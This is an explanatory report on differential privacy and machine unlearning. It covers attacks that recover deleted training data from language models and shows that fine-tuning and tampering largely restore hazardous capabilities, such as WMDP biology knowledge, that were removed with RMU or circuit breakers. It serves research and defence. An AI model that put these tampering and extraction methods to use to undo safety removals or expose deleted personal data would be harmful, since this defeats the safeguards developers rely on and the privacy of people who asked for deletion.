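The epsilons add up, even if someone chooses the second question after seeing the answer to the first. If Alice's two hospitals had each published their figures with an ε of 1, an employer who knew all the other records and gave her a 1 per cent chance of having AIDS could have raised that estimate to at most 6.9 per cent by combining the two sets of figures. This limit would have held even if the hospitals did not know about each other, and however cleverly the employer matched the figures, because nothing a reader does with an output can increase its ε.

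However, the total grows with each release. A database that answers 25 questions about the same people, at an ε of 1 each, reaches a total ε of 25, the value in the last row of the table. A publisher who wants to keep the total down has to add more noise or stop answering. Some groups of questions add less to the total than their number suggests. For example, if patients are counted by illness and each patient is listed under only one, removing a patient changes only one count, so the noise does not have to grow with the number of illnesses.

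ε also adds up across the people in a group. If ε is 1 for each person, the limit for a household of five is e⁵, or about 148. Dwork expected and wanted the protection to break down for large groups, because a statistical database is meant to publish facts about large groups.

### The smoker and the insurer

Kasiviswanathan and Smith give an example of what differential privacy allows. A health insurer that knows of no link between smoking and lung disease reads a clinical study that finds one. The insurer then raises premiums for smokers, including those who took no part in the study.

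Suppose the insurer had given each customer a 1 per cent chance of lung disease and now gives smokers 10 per cent, an elevenfold rise in the odds. This could happen even if the study had used an ε of 0.1, for which the table gives a limit of 1.1 times, because that limit applies to an attacker who is deciding between two neighbouring datasets. The insurer did not know how smoking and disease were related, so each sick smoker in the study raised its estimate of the risk for every other smoker. Its estimate for this customer drew on thousands of records, and her own had little effect.

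Differential privacy provides a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker already knows. Kasiviswanathan and Smith compare what an attacker concludes from the real release with what he would conclude from the same output if the procedure had used a blank in place of one person's record. Differential privacy keeps these two sets of conclusions close. With an ε of 0.1, the probability he gives to any statement differs by at most about 10.5 percentage points between the two cases.

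Tschantz and colleagues apply this to research suggesting that a neural network can predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If the researchers had trained the network with differential privacy, each volunteer's photograph would have had almost no effect on it. But anyone with the network and a picture of a volunteer could still guess his orientation. Withdrawing from the study would not protect him unless the other volunteers withdrew too.

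### Does differential privacy assume that people are unrelated?

In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala challenged the popular claim that differential privacy makes no assumptions about the data. They argued that a privacy definition should hide the evidence that a person took part, which may extend well beyond that person's own record. For example, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two then link their accounts. Deleting Bob's account and links leaves the link between Alice and Charlie, which would not exist without him.

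Kifer and Machanavajjhala also showed that a guarantee with no assumptions at all would be useless, a result often called "no free lunch". Their fuller 2014 paper, *Pufferfish*, states it as a theorem. Suppose a publisher wants to limit what any attacker can learn about Bob's record, whatever the attacker believes beforehand. One possible attacker is sure that the data are one of two tables, which differ in Bob's record and perhaps in thousands of others. If he could tell which table was real, he would know Bob's record, so the publisher must make every output almost equally likely under both tables. The same argument applies to any two tables that differ in anyone's record, so a hospital with no cancer patients and one with 10,000 would have to publish much the same thing.

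Since some assumptions are unavoidable, Kifer and Machanavajjhala want publishers to write them down. Their framework, Pufferfish, asks an expert on the data to specify:

- the possible secrets, such as "Bob has cancer"
- the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart
- the attackers, each represented by a probability distribution over the possible datasets.

A procedure passes if its output never changes a listed attacker's odds between a listed pair of statements by more than a factor of e^ε. The expert chooses what to protect by choosing the pairs. If he pairs "Bob has cancer" with "Bob has AIDS" but does not pair "Bob is ill" with "Bob is healthy", the output may reveal that Bob is ill but not which disease he has.

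Differential privacy is a special case of Pufferfish in which every listed attacker believes that people's records are independent. If the expert adds an attacker who believes that some records are related, some differentially private procedures will break Pufferfish's limit on the odds. In 2012, Kifer and Machanavajjhala's *A rigorous and customizable framework for privacy* described this as a proof that differential privacy "assumes independence between records". The 2014 version is more careful and presents the extra leakage as a failure to meet Pufferfish's own limit.

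Pufferfish again requires a guess about what outsiders know, which differential privacy had avoided. Kifer and Machanavajjhala accept that an expert who leaves out a plausible attacker will get a poor guarantee. In a related scheme from *Blowfish Privacy* (He, Machanavajjhala and Ding, 2014), the publisher states a policy that lists the secrets and any facts about the data that outsiders may already know.

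Tschantz and colleagues accept the mathematics but deny that differential privacy assumes independence. In their example, Ada and her son Byron are considering joining a survey about a genetic disease. Suppose for simplicity that Byron has the disease if and only if Ada does. An attacker who knows this, and knows everyone else's records, can look for a difference of two in the published count. If ε is 1, the count can change his odds that Ada has the disease by a factor of e², which raises a 1 per cent prior to 6.9 per cent, whereas a factor of e would raise it to 2.7 per cent. Differential privacy therefore does not limit the change in an attacker's odds about Ada's health to a factor of e^ε.

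Differential privacy does limit the effect of Ada's answer. Tschantz and colleagues distinguish Ada's health from the survey's record of her. If someone altered only that record, Byron's would stay the same, however closely he and Ada are related, and the probability of any output would change by a factor of at most e^ε. If someone could alter Ada's genes before Byron's birth, his genes and record would change too, and the probability could change by a factor of up to e^(2ε). But the definition concerns changes to a single record. Tschantz and colleagues prove that differential privacy is equivalent to limiting the effect of each record in this way for every possible population, without requiring the records to be independent.

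The example also shows that a less informed attacker can sometimes learn more. Someone who already knows Byron's health also knows Ada's, so they can learn nothing new about it from the survey, but someone who knows only that mother and son are alike can learn much more. A publisher who tests a release only against an attacker who knows all the other records can therefore underestimate how much the release reveals.

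On the causal reading, taking part will make little difference to whether Ada is harmed, and an engineer can check this by examining the procedure alone. But if she wants to know whether anyone will find out that she has the disease, that depends on her relatives, the other participants and the attacker's beliefs. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, distinguishes between secrets that come from you, which the method protects, and secrets about you, which it may not. He doubts that the second kind is a matter of privacy, because preventing such inferences would also prevent scientists from learning from data.

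Tschantz and colleagues describe more accurately what differential privacy guarantees, since its limit on each record's effect holds whether or not people are related. But Kifer and Machanavajjhala's warning still applies to anyone who presents differential privacy as protection for every fact about a person. Anyone using the causal reading must also decide what counts as a person's data. In Bob's case, Tschantz and colleagues suggest modelling all the effects of his joining the network, including the link between Alice and Charlie, although they admit such models are hard to get right.

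### Facts that are not about one person

Developers who want to keep dangerous knowledge from an attacker need a guarantee close to the one Dalenius described, that the attacker will know no more about the subject after using the model than before. Differential privacy instead compares a model trained on a certain document with one trained without it. If a thousand documents support a general scientific fact, such as the link between smoking and lung disease, a model can learn it without any one of them.

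The limit weakens quickly for groups of documents because their ε values add up. If ε is 1 for each document, a thousand documents together could change the probability of any output by a factor of up to e^1000, which is no limit in practice. A developer could cut ε to 0.001, which would reduce that factor to at most e. But the definition treats all documents alike, so the model would also struggle to learn harmless facts that rest on a thousand documents, and would be of little use.

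Differential privacy could limit how much a model reveals about a detail that appears in only one document, much as it does for a single medical record. Most dangerous knowledge appears in more than one document, so to protect it a developer would have to limit how far the model's answers can move an attacker from his prior on particular questions. The no-free-lunch result implies that no useful model can meet such a limit for every possible prior, so the developer would have to specify which attackers the limit covers and what they already know.

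## Can deleted training data be recovered from an unlearned model?

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about a record from the start, while machine unlearning tries to protect a record after a company has trained a model on it and someone asks for its removal. Privacy laws in the EU and California let people demand that companies delete their data. In draft guidance in 2020, the UK's data protection regulator warned that if a model has been trained on the data, complying may mean retraining the model or deleting it altogether, as Gupta, Jung and colleagues note in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021).

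### What unlearning promises

The forget set is the data that a company has to remove, and the retained data is the rest. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal as a model that closely resembles one trained on the retained data alone. Exact unlearning achieves this by retraining the model on the retained data, while approximate unlearning aims only to approximate the retrained model.

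Gupta and colleagues state the promise in a form that resembles differential privacy. For every set E of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model ∈ E] ≤ e^α × Pr[retrained model ∈ E] + β

Here α and β play the same roles as ε and δ, and both are zero for exact unlearning. The rule limits the ratio in only one direction. It forbids results that would make an observer suspect the company had not retrained, but allows results that make the observer more confident that it had. Most approximate methods for language models come with no values for α and β, and researchers judge them by tests.

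The rule compares the new model with a retrained one and leaves out the old model, which other people may still have. Suppose a hospital publishes that 20 of its patients have a certain disease. Mr Hall asks it to delete his record, so it recounts from scratch and publishes 19. It would have published the same number if it had never held his record, so the recount meets the strictest definition of unlearning. But anyone who kept the first figure and knows that only Mr Hall's record was removed can tell that he has the disease.

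Applying differential privacy to the first count would have limited what a reader could learn by comparing the two counts, but unlearning alone does not limit this.

### An earlier copy of the model

People who use open-weight models often keep old versions, for instance because they have fine-tuned them. Customers who use a model through a company's service cannot keep a copy of it, but they can save its answers.

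*Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared image classifiers before and after unlearning. The difference between the two sets of weights approximates the deleted images' effect on training, and an attacker with both sets could use it to reconstruct what a deleted image looked like. An attacker who saw only the classifiers' answers could still infer which category the deleted images belonged to. Both attacks worked after exact as well as approximate unlearning.

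Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with language models in *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure* (which also appeared as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*), trying to extract deleted passages word for word. As side information, their attacker has the probabilities that the old and new models give to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and the beginning of each deleted record. In most of their tests, he knows the first half of a sentence and has to recover the second half. They argue that knowing the beginning is realistic for structured records, since someone interested in a particular patient may already know her name, date of birth and the date of her visit.

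The attack treats the old model's probabilities as a blend of the new model's and those of the deleted text. To undo the blend, it starts from the new model and moves in the direction of the old one, then keeps going:

log q = log p_new + w × (log p_old − log p_new)

Here q is a score for how well a token fits the deleted text, and the weight w sets how far q moves from the new model's probabilities. When w = 1, q equals the old model's probability, and when w = 2, q = p_old² ÷ p_new.

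Suppose the old model gives token A a probability of 0.3 and token B 0.4, while the new model gives A 0.1 and B 0.5. With a weight of 2, the scores are

- A: 0.3² ÷ 0.1 = 0.9
- B: 0.4² ÷ 0.5 = 0.32

With only the old model, the attacker would choose B. The attacker instead chooses A, because A's probability fell to a third of its old value when the company removed the data. That drop suggests that the deleted text contained A.

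Very unlikely tokens can distort the scores. A token whose probability fell from one in a million to one in ten trillion would score 10, higher than both A and B, although it is probably nonsense. Wu and colleagues therefore consider only tokens that the old model rated at least a hundred-thousandth as likely as its top token.

The attack was tested on two small models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B. Each was fine-tuned on a set of documents, and then the original model was fine-tuned again without a tenth of them, which is exact unlearning for those documents. The table shows how often the attacker recovered the rest of a deleted passage exactly. The datasets are BBC news articles, texts about fictitious authors, and biology papers on ordinary research.

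| Deleted text | Model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (MUSE) | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News (MUSE) | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Authors (TOFU) | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Authors (TOFU) | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers (WMDP) | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers (WMDP) | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

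An auditor who tested only the new model would have found almost nothing and passed it. But the new model helped an attacker who had kept the old one, much as the second hospital's table helped Alice's employer. In another test, 100 of 1,000 invented patient records were deleted. An attacker could recover none of the deleted data from the new model alone, 14 per cent from the old model alone and 21 per cent by using both.

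These models are small and several years old, but the attack also worked on the larger Mixtral-8x7B, raising the rate from 1.8 to 5.5 per cent. The gain was smaller when the old model had memorised the documents more thoroughly, because there was less left to add. The best weight was 2.0 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama2-7B. A real attacker has no deleted text to check his guesses against, so he might choose a worse weight and recover less.

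### Three defences of exact unlearning

A company could reply that it did what it promised. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) criticises the standard definition, but it too excludes before-and-after comparisons from its threat model, arguing that the right to be forgotten does not cover attacks that rely on information published before the request. This is reasonable for whatever the old model reveals by itself, because no company can recall a file that people have downloaded. It is less convincing for what an attacker can learn only by comparing the old model with the new one. Someone with the old Phi-1.5 could extract 10 per cent of the deleted news passages, and the release of the new version more than doubled that share. Without that release, the people who asked for deletion would have had more privacy from this attacker.

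It could also reply that the old model had already leaked most of what the attacker found. That is true of Llama2-7B on the news articles, where the old model's rate was 88 per cent of the combined rate. For Phi-1.5, the figure was 45 per cent on the news articles and 36 per cent on the biology papers, so more than half of the combined rate came from the comparison.

A company's most practical defence is to withhold the model's probabilities. The attack needs them from both the original and the unlearned model, and many commercial services return only text. Wu and colleagues accept that their method may not apply to such services, or to an attacker who did not save enough of the original model's output. A developer who publishes the weights cannot use this defence.

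Such a developer could make the comparison less informative, but Wu and colleagues found no effective way to do this without hurting the model's performance. Adding unrelated documents during retraining, up to ten times as many as in the forget set, reduced extraction only slightly. Adding random noise to the training updates worked better, but enough noise to bring extraction down to roughly the old model's level left the new model barely better on the retained documents than it was before any fine-tuning.

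The attack was less effective after approximate unlearning. On the fictitious authors, Phi-1.5's rate rose from 7.0 per cent to between 7.3 and 9.0 per cent, depending on the method, compared with 12.0 per cent after exact unlearning. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the damage done by approximate methods. Most of them made the model much worse at everything, so the differences between the old and unlearned versions no longer pointed clearly to the deleted text. This gives little reason to prefer approximate methods, because they are vulnerable to attackers who have never seen the old model.

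### Retraining on text without the answer

An attacker who can fine-tune an unlearned model may be able to recover deleted material. Training the model on the deleted text itself would prove little, since any model would learn from that. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues used text that did not contain the answers. Their attacker has some related material and either the model's weights or access to a fine-tuning service, but not the original model or the whole forget set.

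In one test, the researchers made Phi-1.5 unlearn everything about ten fictitious authors. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about some of the authors' books and asked about others. Before unlearning, the model could name *Le Petit Sultan* as a book by one of the authors. Afterwards it gave a wrong title, but fine-tuning it on text about another of his books, *Promise by the Seine*, restored the right answer. In a second test, the researchers made Llama-2-7b unlearn the Harry Potter novels and fine-tuned it on excerpts that never mentioned Hermione Granger. The model then gave her name in answer to a question about her.

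This method, called benign relearning, recovered the missing names and titles in more than 70 per cent of attempts when the unlearning was light. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder. In the test on authors, the attacker's success fell after about 40 training steps, so more relearning did not always help.

The invented book is better evidence than Hermione, whose name appears all over the internet. Neither the fine-tuning text nor the outside world could have supplied the book's title, so it must have remained in the weights. Unlike the before-and-after comparison, relearning therefore shows that the unlearning failed to meet its own definition, because a model retrained without the data on these authors would have had no title to recover. Developers who use the same methods to remove dangerous knowledge face the same problem.

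Hu, Fu and colleagues thought that relearning worked because the new text was related in subject to the deleted text. A later benchmark, BLUR, seemed to confirm this, since closely related text restored more than loosely related text. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that BLUR measured recovery after one pass through each set of text, and the sets differed in size, so models trained on larger sets had received more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of training steps and took the best result, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

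They then tested another explanation, that what matters is the form of the sentences. They made a model unlearn ten fictitious authors and checked whether it could still answer questions such as "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City?" They compared two sets of relearning text:

- other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born
- questions that asked for full names in the same form, but about different authors.

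Yoon and colleagues measured how similar two sentences are by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, on a scale where 1 means identical. The questions about different authors had a similarity of 0.45 to the deleted questions, and those about the same authors had a similarity of 0.23.

With all three unlearning methods tested, training on the questions in the same form restored the deleted names more effectively than training on questions about the same authors. One method was gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the deleted text less likely. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions in the same form brought names back within a few updates, while questions about the same authors brought back none even after long training. SCRUB, the method that suppressed the names fastest, was also among the easiest to undo.

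Yoon and colleagues found that training on sentences with the same form as the deleted ones changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the deleted sentences themselves. One reading is that unlearning had mostly made the model less likely to complete sentences of that form, and training on more of them reversed this. Their remedy is to paraphrase the forget set into many different forms before unlearning, which made relearning much less effective and did less harm to the model's other abilities.

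If they are right, a threat model that covers only what the attacker knows about the deleted subject is too narrow. The attacker may need no facts about the ten authors, only an idea of how the company phrased its training examples. That phrasing may not be hard to guess if the model was fine-tuned on standard forms, such as medical notes.

Formal guarantees do not always prevent this kind of failure. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025) studied methods proven to produce an unlearned model that is statistically close to a retrained one. If an attacker slightly alters a deleted example, the unlearned model may still recognise it when a retrained model does not.

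### Refusals that reveal what was deleted

In the attacks above, the attacker knows what to ask and wants the answer. Sometimes the sensitive information is which questions the model won't answer. If a clinical assistant answers ordinary questions about a patient but declines to discuss HIV treatment in relation to her, the refusal alone suggests a link between the two.

In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could find deleted questions without knowing them in advance. The attacker sees only the model's text output and has no access to the weights, the forget set or the model from before unlearning. His side information is a collection of questions that the company did not delete. The attack takes names and phrasings from these questions, combines them, and looks for combinations that produce unusual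 refusals.

It always identified the person or pair of companies that the model had unlearned. The table shows how many of the deleted questions it then found and what share of its proposed questions were correct. Each figure is an average over three language models and three unlearning methods.

| Benchmark | Possible combinations | Questions asked | Deleted questions found | Proposals that were correct |
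|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 1,278 | 500 | 86% | 68% |
| PISTOL | 18,216 | 1,000 | 95% | 66% |
| TOFU | 804,138 | 5,000 | 87% | 58% |

The usual test of unlearning did not predict which models were vulnerable. With one method, the models' answers on PISTOL shared no words with the deleted answers, which is a perfect score, yet the attack found 96 per cent of the deleted questions. The attack found fewer questions (78 per cent on average) with LUNAR, which steers the model towards the sort of answer it gives about unfamiliar subjects, but a larger share of the attacker's proposals were right.

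The benchmarks favor the attacker. Two of them build their questions from fixed patterns, so the attacker can tell from the retained questions almost exactly what a deleted one looks like. A language model judged the matches and counted a proposal as correct if it was on the same topic as a deleted question. In all the tests, the person or company also appeared in the retained data. Au and colleagues consider this normal, because people usually want to remove private facts rather than every mention of themselves. However, someone who appeared only in the forget set would not be on the attacker's list of names.

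This attack does not use probabilities, so withholding them would not stop it. Limiting the number of questions per customer might. Exact unlearning would also stop it, because a retrained model has not been trained to refuse those questions. A company that retrains would instead be exposed to anyone who had kept the old version.

Other researchers have found traces without searching for refusals. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) could tell from a model's behaviour and internal activity that it had undergone unlearning. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2025) describes an audit that could detect with very high confidence that particular texts had been in a model's training data, even after the model had unlearned them.

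### When people leave because of what a model revealed

An attacker may also know why people asked for deletion. If security researchers show that a model exposes the members of a small group, many of those members will ask the company to delete their data, so their requests depend on the model. Gupta and colleagues call such requests adaptive and showed that the proofs behind several unlearning methods fail for them.

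One of these methods, SISA, reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning. It divides the training data at random into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. To delete a record, the company retrains only the model whose part contained it. If the deletion requests do not depend on the published models, the result is statistically identical to full retraining.

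Gupta and colleagues give a simple case in which an outsider can easily tell an unlearned system from a retrained one, even though the company followed the method exactly. Every example appears twice in the data, and SISA divides the data into three parts and trains one model on each. Each model gives the right label for examples it has seen and a blank for all others. For about two-thirds of the examples, the two copies fall into different parts, so two of the three models give the right label and win the vote. If everyone whose example the system labels correctly then asks for deletion, each remaining example has both copies in the same part. Only one model labels it correctly, so the vote is always wrong. Full retraining would have divided the remaining data afresh and again got about two-thirds right.

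The failure also occurs outside this artificial case. Neural networks tend to be more confident about images they trained on, so anyone who can see the separate models can guess which part of the training data contains a given image. Gupta and colleagues used these guesses to aim their deletion requests at half of the parts. On three standard image datasets, the separate models' accuracy then showed a pattern that full retraining would not have produced.

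Their repair is to apply differential privacy to the random choices made in training, such as how SISA divides the data, so that published answers reveal little about them. Each answer uses up some of the privacy allowance, and when it runs out the company has to retrain in full. Gupta and colleagues admit that their theorem gives no useful numbers in most realistic settings, but in their experiments much less noise than it requires was enough to defeat the attack, and accuracy fell only modestly. They also recommend that companies state the values of α, β and γ (the chance that the guarantee fails for a given series of requests) when they advertise deletion, because a guarantee with large values means little.

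Chourasia and Shah argue that adaptive deletion requests can defeat even full retraining. In their example, the "model" is the sum of three records: −2, 2 and a secret that is either −1 or 1. The first published sum therefore equals the secret. Suppose that everyone with a negative number asks for deletion if this sum is negative, and everyone with a positive number does if it is positive.

| Secret record | First sum | Records deleted | New sum |
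|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 |

In both cases the secret record is gone, and the company has recalculated the sum from scratch. But an attacker who never saw the first sum, and knows only how people would react to it, can still work out the secret from the second. This is possible because the first sum included the secret and affected who stayed in the data.

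Real users are not this predictable, so the example shows that the standard definition can fail, but not how often it does. Chourasia and Shah propose protecting the retained records with differential privacy as well. If the first sum had revealed little about any one record, the later requests could not have revealed much about the secret. Their method adds noise throughout training, which protects the people who remain and gradually reduces the influence of those who have left. The company must also keep no hidden partial results from earlier training. Some unlearning methods save such results to speed up later deletions, and these can leak a deleted record gradually over many later versions of the model, even when no single version reveals it.

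## Does a capability removed from trained weights stay removed?

Developers use many of the same unlearning methods when they want to remove a whole subject, such as hazardous biology, from a trained model.

### A harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Researchers need questions about the dangerous subject to check whether a removal has worked, but publishing good ones could help an attacker. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore wrote questions about closely related knowledge, such as an earlier step or a neighbouring topic. The test, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so a model that guesses scores about 25 per cent.

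Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after removal, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the sensitive ones. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that knows the separate facts may still be unable to combine them into a plan.

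### What the methods change inside the network

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Li and colleagues' removal method, RMU, scrambles the activations on dangerous text. It fine-tunes the model to make this sum as small as possible:

average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² on dangerous text + α × average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² on ordinary text

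Here h_old and h_new are the activations at one chosen layer before and after the change, and ‖ ‖² is a squared distance. The direction u is random, c sets how far to push the activations, and α sets how much ordinary text counts. The first term drives the activations on dangerous text towards the same meaningless values, which later layers cannot use. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. RMU adjusts only three layers, so most of the network's weights stay unchanged.

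On the model Yi-34B, RMU cut the WMDP biology score from 75.3 to 30.7 per cent, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.6 to 70.6. RMU was less precise on nearby subjects, and a smaller model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the scrambled activations. The classifiers did little better than chance, which the researchers took as a sign that RMU did more than hide the knowledge.

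Circuit breaking targets harmful answers of any kind. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) collected examples of such answers and trained a model to bring the cosine similarity between its new and original activations on them down to 0. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, so this training turned the activations in a direction unrelated to the original one. A second loss term again protected ordinary text. When the altered model starts on a harmful answer, its processing breaks down and it cannot finish.

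Circuit breaking reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with from 38.1 per cent to 3.8 per cent, averaged over nine kinds of attack and a test with no attack. The model's conversational ability barely changed. However, none of the nine attacks retrained the model.

### Gone or hidden?

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose a developer trains a model on that fact and then removes it. If the removal is complete, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from what they would have been if the founding year were 1949 and the developer had trained on and removed that date instead. If they do, the weights still contain the date, and the developer has only made it harder to reach.

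Nobody can run that experiment on a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test that an attacker could also use. They collected facts that people cannot work out from one another, such as the years of events in the 20th century, and split them into five groups of 157. They made the model Llama 3 8B unlearn all five groups, retrained it on four of them (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. Their measure was

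recovery rate = edited model's score on the fifth group after retraining ÷ original model's score after the same retraining

The recovery rate for facts from the model's original training was at least 88 per cent with each of the three removal methods tested, including RMU, at settings that did little harm to the model's other knowledge.

New learning during retraining cannot explain this result, because the date of one event does not reveal the date of another. Deeb and Roger checked this reasoning with randomly generated birthdays. When they retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays on some of them, it scored at most 31.2 per cent on the others, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Dividing by the original model's score also cancels out any general improvement at multiple-choice questions. For the real facts, independence depends on how carefully the researchers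 chose them, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on biology text also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, which biology text could hardly have taught.

The 88 per cent figure slightly overstates how much knowledge the attacker recovered, because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 75 per cent and guessing would score 25 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of 66 per cent. The attacker would then have recovered 82 per cent of the original model's advantage over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

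The test can show that knowledge was hidden, but it cannot prove that knowledge is gone, because a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass. The test also needs facts that do not depend on one another, so it does not suit a skill such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with the rest.

Facts learned in fine-tuning were harder to recover. When Deeb and Roger taught the model the random birthdays and then removed them, two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35 per cent, where guessing would give at least 25 per cent. Unlearning benchmarks with fictitious authors also teach the model facts in fine-tuning before removing them, so they may make a method look more effective than it would be on dangerous knowledge from the original training.

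### How much retraining it takes

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied eight removal methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting models. Some attacks changed only the text sent to the model, and others tampered with its activations or weights. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. The table shows WMDP biology scores for the original model and four of the methods. ELM is another removal method, and TAR is one designed to resist tampering.

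| Method | After removal | Best attack through text | Best tampering attack | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

For circuit breaking, the best text-based attack raised the score by two points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. TAR resisted tampering, but only because it had damaged the model so badly that the model could barely hold a conversation. Tampering undid more than 30 points of the effect of every method that left the model usable. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points.

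These results matter for closed models too, because evaluators can use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what customers might extract, even if customers cannot fine-tune the model themselves. On 64 of the 65 edited models, fine-tuning recovered at least as much of the removed capability as the best attack through text. It also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 when compared with a separate set of attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private.

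Work from 2026 has found that similar amounts of fine-tuning restore much of the removed capability in newer models. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), 25 steps of fine-tuning on 100 examples raised Qwen3-8B's score on the biology questions from 38.9 to 61.0 per cent, compared with 64.8 per cent before removal. After 100 steps, the score reached 64.5 per cent with the standard removal method and 58.4 per cent with the paper's own method, LOCUS. The LOCUS result is better, but it is still 84 per cent of the way from guessing to the original score. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports a larger improvement. With up to 50 examples, an attacker needed 820 steps to regain 90 per cent of the original performance, compared with 290 for an older method.

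Such comparisons can mislead in two ways. A model may resist retraining because it has become bad at everything, as happened with TAR. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found this general damage in several models that recovered little of the removed capability. Researchers may also have used attacks that were too weak. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that some methods slowed relearning when each training step was small, but none of the tested methods prevented it once the researchers tried enough step sizes. Hossain, Kowal and Tseng (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences largely failed when the attacks were tuned to each model.

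Researchers disagree about what side information the attacker needs. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten unrelated examples restored most of what RMU had removed. In *Beyond Forgetting*, unrelated text did not work, but a few samples on the removed subject or a related one restored the knowledge fully. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that indirect text recovered far less than the forgotten examples. With enough training, though, the knowledge came back whichever method had removed it. A cautious developer should assume that the attacker has some text on the subject, since ordinary biology papers were enough for Che and colleagues.

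Even complete removal would not guarantee slow relearning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a model that has a single weight, a. The input X is either 1 or −1, the right answer is always X, and the model's answer is a × X. Setting a to 0 removes all information about X from the model's answer, which is then always 0. But the error on any example is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0, so one gradient step with learning rate 1 moves a to 1 and makes every answer right.

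The example concerns a rule that training examples can teach. An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, could not return this way if it had really been removed. But dangerous capabilities include skills as well as facts, and a model with strong, broad training may relearn a skill quickly. Rosati and colleagues also show that the number of steps this takes depends on which weights a developer uses to represent the network, because many different sets of weights can give identical answers but learn at different speeds. In one comparison on a very small language model, switching to an equivalent set cut recovery from 280 steps to 25.

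### Copying the edited model into a new one

If hidden knowledge survives in the old weights, a developer could start again with new ones. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* using distillation, which trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model.

Lee and colleagues first tested whether a model's weights can retain a capability that its behaviour no longer shows. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and a second on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical, and trained a third model, with random starting weights, to do the same. All three now behaved alike, so no test of their answers would have revealed which one had originally been trained on Korean. But when the three were fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual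 model learned it much faster than the other two.

A developer seldom has a perfect English-only teacher, so Lee and colleagues next used a teacher that had merely unlearned Korean. The student copied the teacher's English but not its hidden Korean, and in some cases relearned Korean almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on it.

Training a student from scratch is expensive. In a cheaper version called UNDO, the developer damages the edited model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

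starting weights = (1 − α) × edited weights + α × β × random noise

When α is 0, the student starts as a copy of the edited model, including any capability still hidden in it, and as α approaches 1, little of the old network remains. More damage made the removed capability harder to relearn but took more computing to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing, and the developer had to label only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

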